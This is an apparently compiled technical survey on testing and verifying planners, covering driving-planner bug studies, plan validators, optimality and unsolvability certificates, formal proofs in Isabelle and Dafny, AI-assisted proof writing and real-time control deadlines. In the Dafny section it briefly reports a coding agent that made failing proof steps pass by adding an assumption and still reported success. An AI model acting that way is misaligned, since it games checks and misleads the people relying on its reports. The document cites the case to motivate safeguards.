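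A score can also stop a search too early when the system under test is itself a planner. Suppose a tester looks for battery levels at which the rover with two sites finishes with little charge, and uses the remaining charge as the score. As the starting level falls from 20 to 15, the remaining charge falls from 5 to 0. At 14 the rover switches to the plan with a charging stop and finishes with 7 units, so a search that moves only to lower scores would stop at 15 and miss any bug in the charging plan.

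### Bugs in driving planners

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, two large open-source driving systems. The most common kinds of repair included those related to path planning, data flow and configuration management. The study included only fixes that changed a single file, so it probably under-represents faults that involve several components. The number of fixes also depends on where developers spend their time, and a module with many fixes isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

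*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) searched for new bugs in Apollo's planner. It used the planner's code to find which driving situations can follow one another, such as a stop sign after ordinary lane following. It combined 30 of the 80 possible transitions with 32 possible behaviours of another vehicle, and a genetic algorithm varied that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Three oracles checked for collisions, a car that stayed still too long and failed missions.

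The 20,635 tests revealed 520 hazardous behaviours, which were traced to 15 causes. The tests reached 84% of the planner's functions and 63% of its decisions. In at least 407 of the 520 cases, the car got stuck or failed its mission without hitting anything, so checking only for collisions would have missed most of them. Some of these non-collision failures are also dangerous, including 54 in which the car didn't carry out an emergency stop.

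Several of the bugs came from small mismatches between parts that each looked reasonable. In one case, the planner allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were at most 3.8 metres apart, a limit based on the lane width in the map plus a small buffer. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so the car never reached its target lane, and the system didn't notify the driver.

Another car stopped at a stop sign and never moved again. Apollo makes a car stop by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine can ignore that wall. The car had to compute a new route just after its front crossed the stop line. The planner then classified the situation as ordinary driving, so the stop-sign routine never ran and the wall kept blocking the car.

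A third case ended in a collision. The car reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead. Full braking should have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres, but the path optimiser, which favoured a comfortable ride, prevented it.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. Their tests involved only one other vehicle and left out parking and yield signs.

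Planners built in different ways also tend to fail differently. *Shift & Drift* (2026) compared driving planners in unfamiliar cities. Planners trained to imitate human drivers had more safety-critical failures, while rule-based ones tended to make too little progress. Testers therefore need an oracle for each kind of failure, or the comparison will favour planners whose failures they don't measure.

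Newer tools use language models to write test scenarios. *PlannerForge* (2026) reports collisions in 20.0% of its generated scenarios, compared with 6.1% for an earlier generator. Tuning the planner's cost function then reduced collisions from 19.0% to 8.4% and raised the success rate from 50.4% to 70.2%. A team that tunes a planner this way needs new scenarios for its final test, because the planner may have improved only on the kind of scenario used for tuning.

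A high collision rate is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any generator can produce more collisions by making them unavoidable. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) compares each generated scenario with its original. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated versions. In 82 scenarios where the vehicle ahead brakes, one planner's failure rate rose from 14% to 57% and the other's from 9% to 28%. In almost all of these failures, the planner's car was at fault for hitting the braking vehicle.

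## Checking each answer with validators and certificates

Tests show how a planner performs on problems that testers choose, but in operation it has to solve other problems too. Engineers can therefore also use a checker to verify every answer before the vehicle acts on it. The search program may be complicated, heavily optimised and even faulty, because the engineers only need to trust the checker, which is much smaller.

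A certifying algorithm produces a certificate along with each answer. An independent checker takes the problem, the answer and the certificate, and confirms that the answer is correct. Each certificate covers only one answer, whereas proving the whole program correct covers every possible input but usually has a prohibitively high overhead (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023, *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*).

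*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) lists three guarantees that an optimal planner gives: its plans are correct, no plans with lower cost exist, and problems it reports as unsolvable have no plan. Each guarantee needs a different kind of evidence. A planner that runs out of time guarantees nothing, so there is nothing to certify.

### Replaying a plan with VAL

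A plan is its own certificate, because a program can replay it. One such program is the plan validator VAL, which the International Planning Competition has used. It reads a domain model, a problem and one or more plans, all written in PDDL, the usual language for planning problems. It executes each plan step by step on the model. If an action's condition fails, VAL reports which facts would have to change for the action to work. On the unsound plan that drives the rover east twice from the charging station, VAL would stop at the second move and point to the boulder in cell (3,1). An engineer can then check whether the planner or the map is wrong.

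For a model as simple as the rover's, a validator needs only a few dozen lines of code. But PDDL also allows actions that overlap in time and quantities that change continuously. Suppose a rover runs a heater while it charges, and its battery must stay above 2 units throughout. VAL must compute the battery level as a function of time and check the whole curve, since the level could dip below 2 between two acceptable endpoints. If such a condition is too complex to check, the user can tell VAL to assume it holds, but then the verdict depends on that assumption. VAL also treats actions less than 0.01 time units apart as simultaneous by default. The user can change this threshold, so a plan with two conflicting actions close together could fail at one setting and pass at another.

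A validator that handles all this is complex enough to have bugs, and a 2010 release of VAL fixed several significant ones. A bug in the validator matters more than one in the planner because no later check would catch it. Researchers have therefore formally proved validators correct for both classical and temporal planning, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) recount in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. These proofs show that the program matches a mathematical definition of a valid plan, so an engineer can read that definition instead of the code to learn exactly what the validator accepts.

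### Certifying that no plan exists

When a planner reports that no plan exists, the checker has no plan to replay. The planner can instead give the checker a set of states with three properties: the set contains the starting state, it contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. If these properties hold, the rover stays inside the set whatever it does, so it can never reach the goal.

For the rover with 9 units of charge that has to reach a charging station 10 moves away, the set contains every state in which the battery level is lower than the distance to the station, counted in cells and ignoring boulders. The starting state is in the set because 9 is less than 10. A move lowers the battery level by 1 and the distance by at most 1, and taking a photograph lowers only the battery level, so after either action the battery level is still lower than the distance. No state in the set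 has the rover at the station, because the distance there is 0 and the battery level cannot be below 0. The rover therefore cannot charge in any of these states, and none of them is a goal state.

This one-line description covers 28,800 of the rover's 67,200 states, and the checker doesn't have to go through them one by one. Other problems have no such short description. A planner can always list every state it reached, but with fifteen sites the list could have tens of millions of entries. Wang and Abdulaziz note that, under the usual assumption about PSPACE, certificates can be exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, the length depends on how well the certificate format suits the reason the problem has no plan. Carefully designed formats can give short certificates for large classes of classical planning problems.

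### Certifying that no cheaper plan exists

To show that a plan of cost C is optimal, a planner could add a rule that limits the total cost to C − 1 and then certify that the new problem has no plan. Mugdan and colleagues tried this and found that the limit can make the problem much harder. In their example, n lights each have their own switch, and the goal is to turn them all on. With a good heuristic, A* finds the best plan after expanding n states. Under a limit of n − 1 actions, the same kind of heuristic misses most dead ends, so the search expands 2ⁿ − 1 − n states. For 20 lights, it expands 1,048,555 states instead of 20. A bug in the program that adds the limit would also go undetected.

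Dold and colleagues instead reason about pairs of a state s and the cost c spent to reach it. Their lower-bound certificate shows that no plan costs less than a chosen bound B. It contains an invariant φ(s, c), a statement that must hold for every pair the vehicle can reach below the bound, and proofs of three lemmas:

1. **Initial state:** φ holds for the starting state with cost 0.
2. **Step:** if φ holds for s and c, and an action leads from s to s′ at a total cost c′ below B, then φ holds for s′ and c′.
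3. **Goal:** φ does not hold for any goal state with a cost below B.

Suppose a plan with a cost below B existed. The first lemma implies that φ would hold at the start of the plan, and the second implies that φ would still hold after each action. φ would therefore hold for a goal state with a cost below B, which contradicts the third lemma.

For the rover that has to photograph site A, the shortest plan found takes six actions, so B = 6. Let d be the driving distance around the boulders from the start at (1,1) to the rover's current cell. It is 1 at (1,2), 2 at (1,3), 3 at (2,3), 4 at (3,3) and 5 at site A in (3,2). The basic invariant is that the rover has taken at least d actions. The photograph adds one more, so the full invariant is that the rover has taken at least d actions and, once it has photographed site A, at least 6.

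| Lemma | Why it holds for the rover |
|---|---|
| Initial state | At the start, the cost and d are both 0, and the rover has not photographed site A |
| Step, for a move | The cost rises by 1, and d rises by at most 1 |
| Step, for photographing site A | The rover must be in (3,2), where the cost is at least 5, so it becomes at least 6 |
| Step, for charging or another photograph | The cost rises and d stays the same |
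| Goal | Once the rover has photographed site A, the cost is at least 6 |

The checker only has to compare neighbouring cells, regardless of how the planner found the distances. The map has 173 pairs of neighbouring cells without boulders. If a bug set d to 7 at site A, the step lemma would fail for the move from (3,3), where d is 4. If d were too low somewhere, the certificate could still be valid, but it might prove only a lower bound.

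A lower bound can be useful even when it is less than the number of actions in the plan. If we count cells and ignore boulders, site A is 3 moves from the start, so the same argument proves a lower bound of 4 actions. This is enough to show that the plan meets the earlier requirement of having at most two actions more than the shortest plan. The checker confirms the bound directly, so the team no longer has to assume that the heuristic never overestimates.

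The rover's invariant can ignore the battery because charge doesn't limit this trip. In the earlier problem with sites A and B, a rover that starts with 14 units of charge needs 25 actions, while one that starts with 15 units needs 15 actions. An invariant that ignores the battery can't prove a bound above 15 actions, so the certificate for the 14-unit rover has to describe how charge limits the order of visits.

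In the actual format, each fact is a variable with the value 0 or 1, and the cost is a binary number. The proofs use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities such as 2x + 2y ≥ 3. The checker allows only a few kinds of step, such as adding two constraints, or dividing a constraint by a whole number and rounding up. Dividing the example by 2 gives x + y ≥ 1.5, which rounds up to x + y ≥ 2, so both variables must be 1. The existing program VeriPB can check these proofs. A validator such as VAL replays the plan to establish its cost, and the certificate shows that no plan costs less. In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a valid certificate guarantees its bound.

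### How A* writes its own certificate

A* collects most of the information needed for the certificate during its normal search. When it stops with a plan of cost B, it has closed some of the states it found and left others open. For each closed state, the invariant holds if the cost spent is at least g, the cheapest cost A* found for reaching that state. Every successor of a closed state is either closed or open, so the closed states satisfy the step lemma if the open ones also have a suitable invariant.

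For each open state, g + h is at least B, so continuing from there should not lead to a lower-cost plan. The heuristic's certificate must prove this with its own invariant and similar lemmas. B isn't known until A* finds the plan, so A* logs placeholders during the search and defines them at the end.

This check would catch the faulty heuristic from the first section, which set h to 7 at cell (3,3) and led A* to return ten actions for site A instead of six. The certificate would have to prove that a rover that reaches (3,3) in four actions cannot complete the goal in fewer than ten actions total. But the rover can move to site A with its fifth action and complete the goal by taking the photograph with its sixth. No valid proof exists, so the checker rejects the certificate without anyone needing to know that six actions are enough.

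Dold and colleagues derive that logging slows A* down by at most a constant factor. For each closed state, A* logs one constraint whose length is proportional to the number of facts, and generating the state already takes that much time. For each action it applies there, it logs a derivation in time proportional to the time needed to generate the successor. The result assumes that the heuristic can also log its proofs with constant-factor overhead, which Dold and colleagues show is possible for two common heuristics. These are the pattern database, a stored table of exact costs for a simplified problem, and hᵐᵃˣ, which assumes that facts stay true once they become true and estimates the cost of a set of facts as the highest estimated cost of any fact in it. Their analysis doesn't determine how large the constant is.

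### What certificates cost in practice

Mugdan and colleagues measured the overhead of an earlier certificate format on 1,827 standard planning problems. The planner had 30 minutes and 3.5 GiB of memory per problem, and the checker had another four hours. They ran A* with h set to zero and with hᵐᵃˣ.

| Heuristic | Solved without certificates | Solved with a certificate | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
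| Zero | 700 | 620 | 607 |
| hᵐᵃˣ | 793 | 652 | 558 |

Producing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average. The checker accepted every certificate it finished checking, so it found no wrong claims of optimality. The planner solved more problems with the better heuristic, hᵐᵃˣ, but the checker verified fewer answers. With hᵐᵃˣ, the certificate needs a separate proof for every state that A* skipped because of its heuristic value, and these proofs made some certificates very large. A team that needs certified answers may therefore prefer a planner that solves fewer problems. The newer format may reduce this overhead, particularly for pattern databases, where one proof of the step lemma covers all states. However, Dold and colleagues derived the format's overhead without measuring it.

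Hardware engineers have more experience with similar certificates. They need to show that a circuit can never enter an unsafe state, which is like showing that a planning problem has no plan. In *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking*, Helmert and Schindler report on a 2024 competition for hardware model checkers, the first in the series to require certificates. Checking the certificates usually took a fraction of the time the model checkers took, and it exposed 21 invalid ones. Some of the verdicts may still have been correct, since the bug could have been in the code that writes the certificate, but they needed further investigation before anyone relied on them.

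Helmert and Schindler also prove that planning's lower-bound certificates are a special case of hardware certificates once the proofs of their lemmas are removed. A hardware certificate contains the invariant but no proofs, so its checker has to find them with a SAT solver. Leaving out the proofs makes certificates easier to write, but checking them is coNP-complete, so it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. A planning certificate includes the proofs, and checking it takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and certificate. However, researchers have not yet found efficient certificates for some planning techniques, such as partial-order reduction, which saves time by not exploring every order of actions that don't affect one another.

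A vehicle can easily replay a plan on board, but certificates for refusals and optimality may need more time and storage than it has. The certificates can still help on the ground, where a valid one shows testers that a refusal is correct and not the result of a bug.

### Proof logging in SAT and pseudo-Boolean solvers

Developers of SAT solvers adopted certificates much earlier than planning researchers did. When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, it outputs a log of its reasoning, and a checker confirms each step up to a contradiction. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual SAT competition has required such proofs for about a decade.

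A planner that uses a SAT solver can benefit from this directly. For site A, a proof that the formulas for one to five steps have no solution shows that six actions is the minimum. Showing that no plan exists at all is harder with this method, because the formula must allow for the longest plan that could be necessary. For the five-site rover, that is up to 67,199 steps, one fewer than the number of states. The proof covers only the formula, so someone still has to check the program that translated the planning problem into it.

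Pseudo-Boolean solvers can certify that an answer is optimal too. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how this works in VeriPB's proof format. After finding a solution, the solver adds a constraint that requires a better one. If it can then derive the contradiction 0 ≥ 1, no better solution exists.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) shows how much overhead proof logging adds to mature solvers. Each sequential solver had one hour of processor time per problem and could write up to 100 GB of proof, and the checkers had five hours. The two main tracks had 492 yes-or-no problems and 585 optimisation problems. The table compares the same solvers with and without proof logging, except that the two RoundingSat rows are for different variants.

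| Solver and track | Solved without proofs | Solved with proofs | Solved after excluding uncertified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoundingSat, yes-or-no | 393 | 392 | 387 |
| RoundingSat, optimisation | 321 | 318 | 317 |
| Exact, optimisation | 311 | 297 | 262 |
| HitPBO, optimisation | 308 | 248 | 234 |

RoundingSat lost very few answers, while HitPBO lost about a quarter. The overall loss therefore depends on the solver and how its developers implemented proof logging, as well as on the proof format. Local-PB won both main tracks but did not enter the certified ones, so a user who wanted the fastest solver would have had to give up certificates.

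Proofs also take up storage. The solvers wrote more than 5 TB of them, of which only 700 GB belonged to completed claims that a problem had no solution or that a solution was optimal. The file server could not keep up, so the organisers had to write a file system that compressed the proofs during the runs. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Mugdan and colleagues, because the problems, hardware and limits were different, but they suggest that certification doesn't have to cause a tenfold slowdown.

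### A verified pipeline for temporal planning

Certification is harder when actions take time and overlap. Making existing temporal planners produce short certificates would require major changes to their algorithms, so Wang and Abdulaziz pass the problem to a different kind of program, a model checker for timed automata. A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks that it can read and reset. The pipeline has four stages:

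1. A grounder turns general action templates into concrete actions.
2. An encoder translates the grounded problem into a network of timed automata.
3. The model checker TChecker explores the network. If it finds no way to reach the goal, it produces a certificate.
4. A separate checker confirms the certificate.

Wang and Abdulaziz formally verified the encoder in Isabelle, in about 43,000 lines, roughly half of them written by people and most of the rest by AI models. The certificate checker already had a formal proof. TChecker has none and doesn't need one, because the last stage checks its result. Verifying the encoder and the certificate checker is much easier than verifying a model checker with all its optimisations. A bug in TChecker can still make the pipeline crash or fail to give an answer.

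The encoding gives each action its own automaton, which can be inactive, starting, running or ending. Another automaton reaches its goal location only when the goal holds and no action is still running. In one example, someone has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a single match. The match burns for 5 seconds, and each fuse takes 2 seconds to mend. The person has only one free hand, so the three repairs take 6 seconds and no plan exists. Even for this small problem, the encoding needs 27 clock constraints to prevent conflicting uses of the hand at the same instant. A person reading the automata could easily miss an error, so the encoder needs a proof.

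That proof shows that every valid plan corresponds to a run of the automata that reaches the goal, so if no such run exists, no plan exists. But a run that reaches the goal may not correspond to a valid plan. For example, the encoding checks numerical conditions only at the start and end of an action, so it can allow a run that breaks a condition in between. The pipeline may therefore fail to certify some unsolvable problems, but it cannot wrongly report that a problem is unsolvable.

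In the latest version of their paper, Wang and Abdulaziz tested the pipeline on 397 instances, with a limit of 30 minutes and 48 GiB for each. They compared it with several unverified tools, including the model checkers UPPAAL and nuXmv, which ran on translations from another planner. The table gives the number of instances each tool proved unsolvable.

| Problem | Instances | Verified pipeline | UPPAAL | nuXmv |
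|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mending fuses by match light | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Starting and ending parallel jobs within time limits | 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Treating items in a fixed order | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Carrying pallets, with more battery charge | 128 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Carrying pallets, with less battery charge | 240 | 68 | 54 | 112 |
| Total | 397 | 75 | 66 | 146 |

The pipeline's total is higher than UPPAAL's only because of the last group, where the pipeline got 68 of its 75 results. UPPAAL did at least as well in each of the other groups. The verified pipeline can therefore compete with some unverified tools, but it gave no verdict on 322 instances, mostly because it ran out of time or memory.

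In the pallet problems, robots with limited battery charge have to carry pallets to several places, and whether they can depends on how charge relates to distance. TChecker explores the possible states, and there are more of them when the robots have enough charge to do more. nuXmv instead searches for an invariant that relates the numbers, such as the rover's battery level staying below its distance to the charger. The planner OPTIC recognised 101 of the pallet instances as unsolvable before searching, because no robot had enough charge to move. A pipeline that could certify such arguments might prove many more instances unsolvable.

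### What the checker leaves to trust

Even the verified pipeline relies on software that has not been proved correct. Wang and Abdulaziz list the grounder, the program that reads the PDDL files, the compiler and Isabelle's own tools. The hardware must also work correctly. Their method also excludes some problems, such as those that need numerical variables with fractional values.

A certificate, like a replayed plan, is only as reliable as the model, and this also applies to numerical optimisation. *RPX* (2026) certifies how two versions of an optimisation model relate to each other, but someone still has to check that the model matches the written specification.

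A mistake in grounding can invalidate a certificate that is otherwise correct. Grounding turns the rover's single rule for moving into 6,920 concrete actions, one for each move and each battery level from 1 to 20. Suppose a bug drops all the moves from (1,2) to (1,3). Boulders block every other route from the charging station to site A, so the grounded problem has no plan. The planner correctly reports this, and the checker accepts its certificate, although the original problem has a six-action plan.

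In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) address this weakness by having the grounder log every step of its translation, so that an independent checker can repeat the steps and compare the result. Their system works with a restricted form of first-order logic instead of PDDL, so a planning project can't yet use it directly. In tests on 515 instances, the grounder finished 505, and logging added very little time. Grounding and checking together usually took two to three times as long as grounding alone. The checker ran out of memory on 66 of those 505 instances and out of time on another 3. It hasn't been formally proved correct yet, but Van Caudenberg and colleagues kept it small enough to make a proof feasible.

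## Proving the search program correct

Unlike a certificate, a proof about the search program covers every answer the program can return. It consists of a theorem about what the program does and a derivation that a proof assistant checks step by step. In the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a small kernel checks every theorem by applying the rules of logic. If a bug in a proof-finding tool produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it.

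### What the theorems state

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2021), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified the parts of a planner that surround its SAT solver. An encoder turns a planning problem and a limit of h steps into a logical formula, and a decoder turns a solution of the formula back into a plan. The two main theorems are:

1. If the problem has a valid plan of at most h actions and the encoder returns a formula, the formula has a solution.
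2. If the decoder returns a plan, the plan is valid.

An encoder that reported an error for every problem would satisfy both theorems. Abdulaziz and Kurz therefore also proved that their encoder reports an error only if the problem is malformed, an action has contradictory preconditions, or an action's effects depend on the state. They proved a similar theorem for the decoder.

A plan validator already provides the second guarantee, one plan at a time. A SAT certificate covers only the formula, and the first guarantee extends its result to the planning problem. If the formula for photographing site A in five steps has no solution, the theorem implies that the rover has no plan of five actions or fewer for taking the photograph.

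Both theorems depend on the definition of a valid plan, which someone has to read and judge. Abdulaziz and Kurz took theirs from an earlier verified plan validator. Its developers had also proved some basic facts about the definition, such as that a well-formed action always leads from one valid state to another.

### From an abstract algorithm to running code

An algorithm is easiest to prove correct when it uses mathematical objects such as sets, but a computer needs data structures such as arrays and trees. In stepwise refinement, the engineer proves the abstract algorithm correct, then replaces its mathematical objects one at a time with data structures and proves that each replacement behaves the same way.

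In the rover example, the abstract version of A* could keep a set of the states it has visited. The refined version could use an array with one entry for each of the 67,200 states, numbered by

(cell × 21 + battery level) × 32 + combination of sites photographed

The engineer has to prove that no two states share a number. The theorem about optimal plans then applies without a new proof. If a programmer typed 20 instead of 21, a rover with a full battery in one cell would get the same number as one with an empty battery in the next cell. The planner might discard a useful state because it had already visited a useless one with the same number. The engineer could not complete the proof with this mistake in the program, though tests could easily miss it.

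Abdulaziz and Kurz divided their encoder into a chain of small translations, as developers of verified compilers do, and proved each one correct separately. One translation adds an action that does nothing, so that the six-action plan for site A also fits a limit of ten steps. Another turns variables with many values, such as the battery level, into facts that are true or false. The next writes the formula, in which some clauses require an action's preconditions to hold and others prevent facts from changing unless an action changes them. Without the second kind of clause, the solver could mark site A as photographed while the rover stayed at the charger.

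Refinement also made the program faster. Checking a solution directly from its mathematical definition took minutes even for fairly small problems. A version using balanced search trees was about ten times faster. Isabelle's code generator exported the final program as Standard ML code.

### Speed compared with an unverified planner

Abdulaziz and Kurz compared their encoder with the one in Madagascar, an established SAT-based planner. They ran the same SAT solver on the formulas from both encoders, limiting encoding and solving to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Their encoder was about ten times slower and often ran out of memory. The table shows how many formulas the solver settled across all benchmark domains.

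| Result | Madagascar's formulas | Verified encoder's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Solution found | 6,103 | 4,015 |
| No solution exists | 6,046 | 3,952 |

The verified encoder uses so much memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it, and adds a clause for every pair of actions that interfere with each other. In the rover example, any two of the 6,920 concrete moves interfere because both change the position and the battery level. That makes about 24 million clauses per step, or 144 million for six steps. Madagascar avoids this growth by adding extra variables. But when the verified encoder did finish, the solver needed much less time for its formulas than for Madagascar's, possibly because they lacked the extra variables.

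The comparison also exposed bugs in Madagascar. In at least 24 problem instances, its formula had no solution although a short enough plan existed. A plan validator could not have caught these errors. A verified program can therefore be useful as an oracle for testing a faster one, even if it is too slow to run on the vehicle.

### Decisions with random outcomes

In a Markov decision process, each action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. A solver looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. Value iteration starts with an estimated value for each state. In every round, it replaces each estimate with the highest sum, across the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted expected value of the next state.

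In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) verified value iteration and several related algorithms. They found a mistake in a textbook's correctness proof for one of these algorithms, and had to change its last step before they could prove that its policies are close enough to optimal.

Their theorems apply to exact numbers, but fast programs use floating-point numbers, which have rounding errors. Exact fractions preserve the guarantee but get longer with every round. The table shows how many of 47 benchmark problems each approach solved within four hours and 4 GB of memory.

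| Approach | Problems solved | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Verified value iteration, exact fractions | 24 | Yes |
| The same algorithm with floating-point numbers | 41 | No |
| Value iteration in PRISM, an unverified tool | 35 | No |
| Unverified floating-point program, then a verified exact round (better of two variants) | 40 | Yes |

The combination in the last row works because the stopping rule doesn't depend on where the estimates came from. If a round changes every value by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), where λ is the discount factor, the resulting policy is within ε of optimal. With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, as in these tests, the limit is about 0.0013. If the unverified program supplies bad estimates, the verified program needs more rounds but still accepts only a policy within ε of optimal.

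*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program's floating-point arithmetic, including the direction of rounding. The proof extends down to LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code. The program's speed is competitive with that of leading unverified tools.

### What the proof leaves to trust

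Even after a complete proof, a wrong answer can come from several places:

| Trusted part | Possible fault |
|---|---|
| The proof assistant's kernel | It accepts a false theorem |
| Code generator | The exported program differs from the function in the proof |
| Compiler and hardware | The machine computes something other than what the source code specifies |
| Parser | The program solves a different problem from the one in the file |
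| Output code | The program prints the wrong verdict |
| Domain model | A photograph uses no charge in the model but one unit in reality |

A program whose core algorithm has been proved correct can still misread its input or report the wrong result. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents write verified certificate checkers for several kinds of solver. When testers deliberately swapped the exit calls in one checker, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict. Philipp also found that drat-trim, a widely used unverified checker, reads −010 as −8 because of the leading zero, and so accepts a false proof. Proving only drat-trim's checking rules correct would not have revealed this error.

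A verified compiler such as CakeML can make the trusted part smaller, because a proof about a program compiled with it can extend to the machine code.

These proofs usually don't bound run time or memory either. They often show that a program eventually stops, but not when. Abdulaziz and Kurz's encoder can run out of memory without contradicting any of its theorems, because the theorems describe a mathematical function with no memory limit. Traytel's formalisation of lower-bound certificates leaves out the length of the derivations, so it doesn't confirm that logging slows A* down by at most a constant factor. A planner with a deadline needs a separate argument that it will finish in time.

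### The cost of a proof, and how AI has changed it

Abdulaziz and Kurz wrote about 17,500 lines of proof for a program of about 1,200 lines, or almost 15 for each line of code. Making an algorithm executable can take much of the work. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024) needed about 20,000 lines for a planner that handles larger Markov decision processes, and two thirds of those lines were for generating code.

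The temporal unsolvability pipeline is larger still, at about 43,000 lines, and people wrote a much smaller share of its newer part. Wang and Abdulaziz attribute 83% of the original 27,400 lines to people. They then extended the pipeline to numerical quantities such as battery levels, which took another 15,800 lines. Claude models wrote over 99% of these, including the proof that every valid plan still corresponds to a run of the automata. Line counts are only a rough measure of effort, since an AI-written proof may be longer than necessary.

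Traytel used language models for most of his work too. He steered Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash through the proof that a valid certificate guarantees its bound. Claude Fable 5 then formalised the rest with little interaction, including a proof that the record of a finished A* search yields a valid certificate. That proof assumes the record has certain properties, so a team would still have to show that its own A* program produces records with those properties.

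Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 algorithms, mostly on graphs. The verified A* has 288 lines, including its proof, and took one day. A much harder algorithm, which tests how well connected a graph is, took 9,731 lines and 14 days. The process has four main stages:

1. The model turns a published algorithm into pseudocode and writes a contract, which states what the program may assume and what it must deliver. A person reviews both, and software locks the contract.
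2. The model writes the program and proposes invariants, statements that should hold every time a loop repeats. It tests them on random inputs, which exposes many false ones before anyone tries to prove them.
3. The model writes the proof and revises it until Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, accepts the whole file.
4. Software checks that the model has not changed the contract or added unproved assumptions.

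The person's review matters because the proof shows only that the program meets its contract. If a contract for A* required only a valid path, the program could meet it even with the faulty heuristic that estimates ten actions for site A instead of six. A stronger contract would require an optimal path if the heuristic never overestimates. The team would then have to prove that the rover's heuristic meets this condition.

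The checks in the last stage also matter. Philipp cites a report of a coding agent that made failing proof steps pass by adding an assumption and still reported success. Contradictory assumptions are also dangerous, because any theorem follows from them. Traytel's formalisation includes a concrete planning problem that satisfies all its assumptions, which shows that they are consistent.

Dafny proofs also rest on more trusted software than Isabelle proofs. Dafny translates the conditions it needs to prove into queries for the solver Z3 and relies on Z3's answers. Philipp found queries for which Z3 wrongly reports that no solution exists, though none from his own verification work. His agents extended Z3 to produce certificates. Their verified checkers confirmed Z3's answers to 3,710 of the 3,726 queries behind his programs, and another verified method confirmed the remaining 16.

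### Proving the solver or only its checker

*Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) noted that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, and proposed attaching a proof to each plan instead. Wang and Abdulaziz still think it is most likely infeasible to verify a whole solver that runs as fast as the best unverified ones. Each optimisation needs a proof, and developers have to update the proofs when they change the code.

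A checker avoids most of this work. Wang and Abdulaziz put the verified validator for classical plans at about 3,000 lines, roughly a sixth of the size of the SAT-based planner's proof. Developers can then tune or replace the solver freely, or even have AI write it. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes a competitive solver, with no human-written code, for a class of logical formulas. The AI could not make the solver produce complete proofs for every formula that has no solution, so a checker could not confirm all of the solver's answers.

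A verified checker can be fast. On large SAT certificates, Philipp's checker matched the speed of the fastest unverified checker when both used one processor thread, and took 38% of the unverified checker's time when it used eight.

The case for proving the whole solver correct is strongest when a vehicle needs an answer immediately, because a checker that rejects a plan leaves the vehicle without one. A proof of completeness rules out in advance that the solver will report no plan exists when one does, so the vehicle doesn't need a certificate each time the solver reports this. A proof can also rule out crashes caused by bugs in the solver.

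A project can also verify part of the program and check the answers produced by the rest. Abdulaziz and Kurz verified the encoder, which takes little of the total computing time, and left the difficult search to a SAT solver whose answers a verified checker can confirm. In 2024, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz verified everything except the solver for linear optimisation problems and checked its answers. Their program handled a network with about half a million states in 92 seconds. For larger networks, the unverified solver could not find an exact solution to check.

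For the example rover, proving the whole planner correct now looks reasonable. A* is short, and such proofs take much less work with AI. The rover could then trust the planner's report that no plan exists without needing a certificate, provided the planner's model is right. For a large solver that changes every few months, it makes more sense to prove the checker correct and prepare for cases where it rejects an answer.

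## Optimisers and planners with a deadline

A proof that a search program eventually stops is not enough for a controller that needs a new command every few milliseconds. Model predictive control has the strictest deadlines, since it solves an optimisation problem in every control period. These problems often have more structure than planning problems, and before the vehicle moves, engineers can use that structure to calculate an upper limit on the run time.

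### An optimisation problem every 12.5 milliseconds

Suppose a car has to follow another car at a safe distance, and its controller runs 80 times per second. In each period of 12.5 milliseconds, the controller does four things:

1. It estimates the current state, here the gap and the two speeds.
2. It uses a model to predict how the state would change under a sequence of accelerations for the next 80 periods, or one second.
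3. It looks for the sequence with the lowest cost that respects all limits. The cost penalises a wrong gap and harsh acceleration, and the limits include the strength of the brakes.
4. It applies the first acceleration and discards the other 79.

Planning ahead keeps the first acceleration from causing problems later, even though the controller discards the rest of the plan. The controller gets a new measurement in the next period, so it can also correct for errors in its model. But if the optimiser finishes late, the car keeps following an old command. At 25 metres per second, it travels 31 centimetres during one missed period and 25 metres during a search that takes a second.

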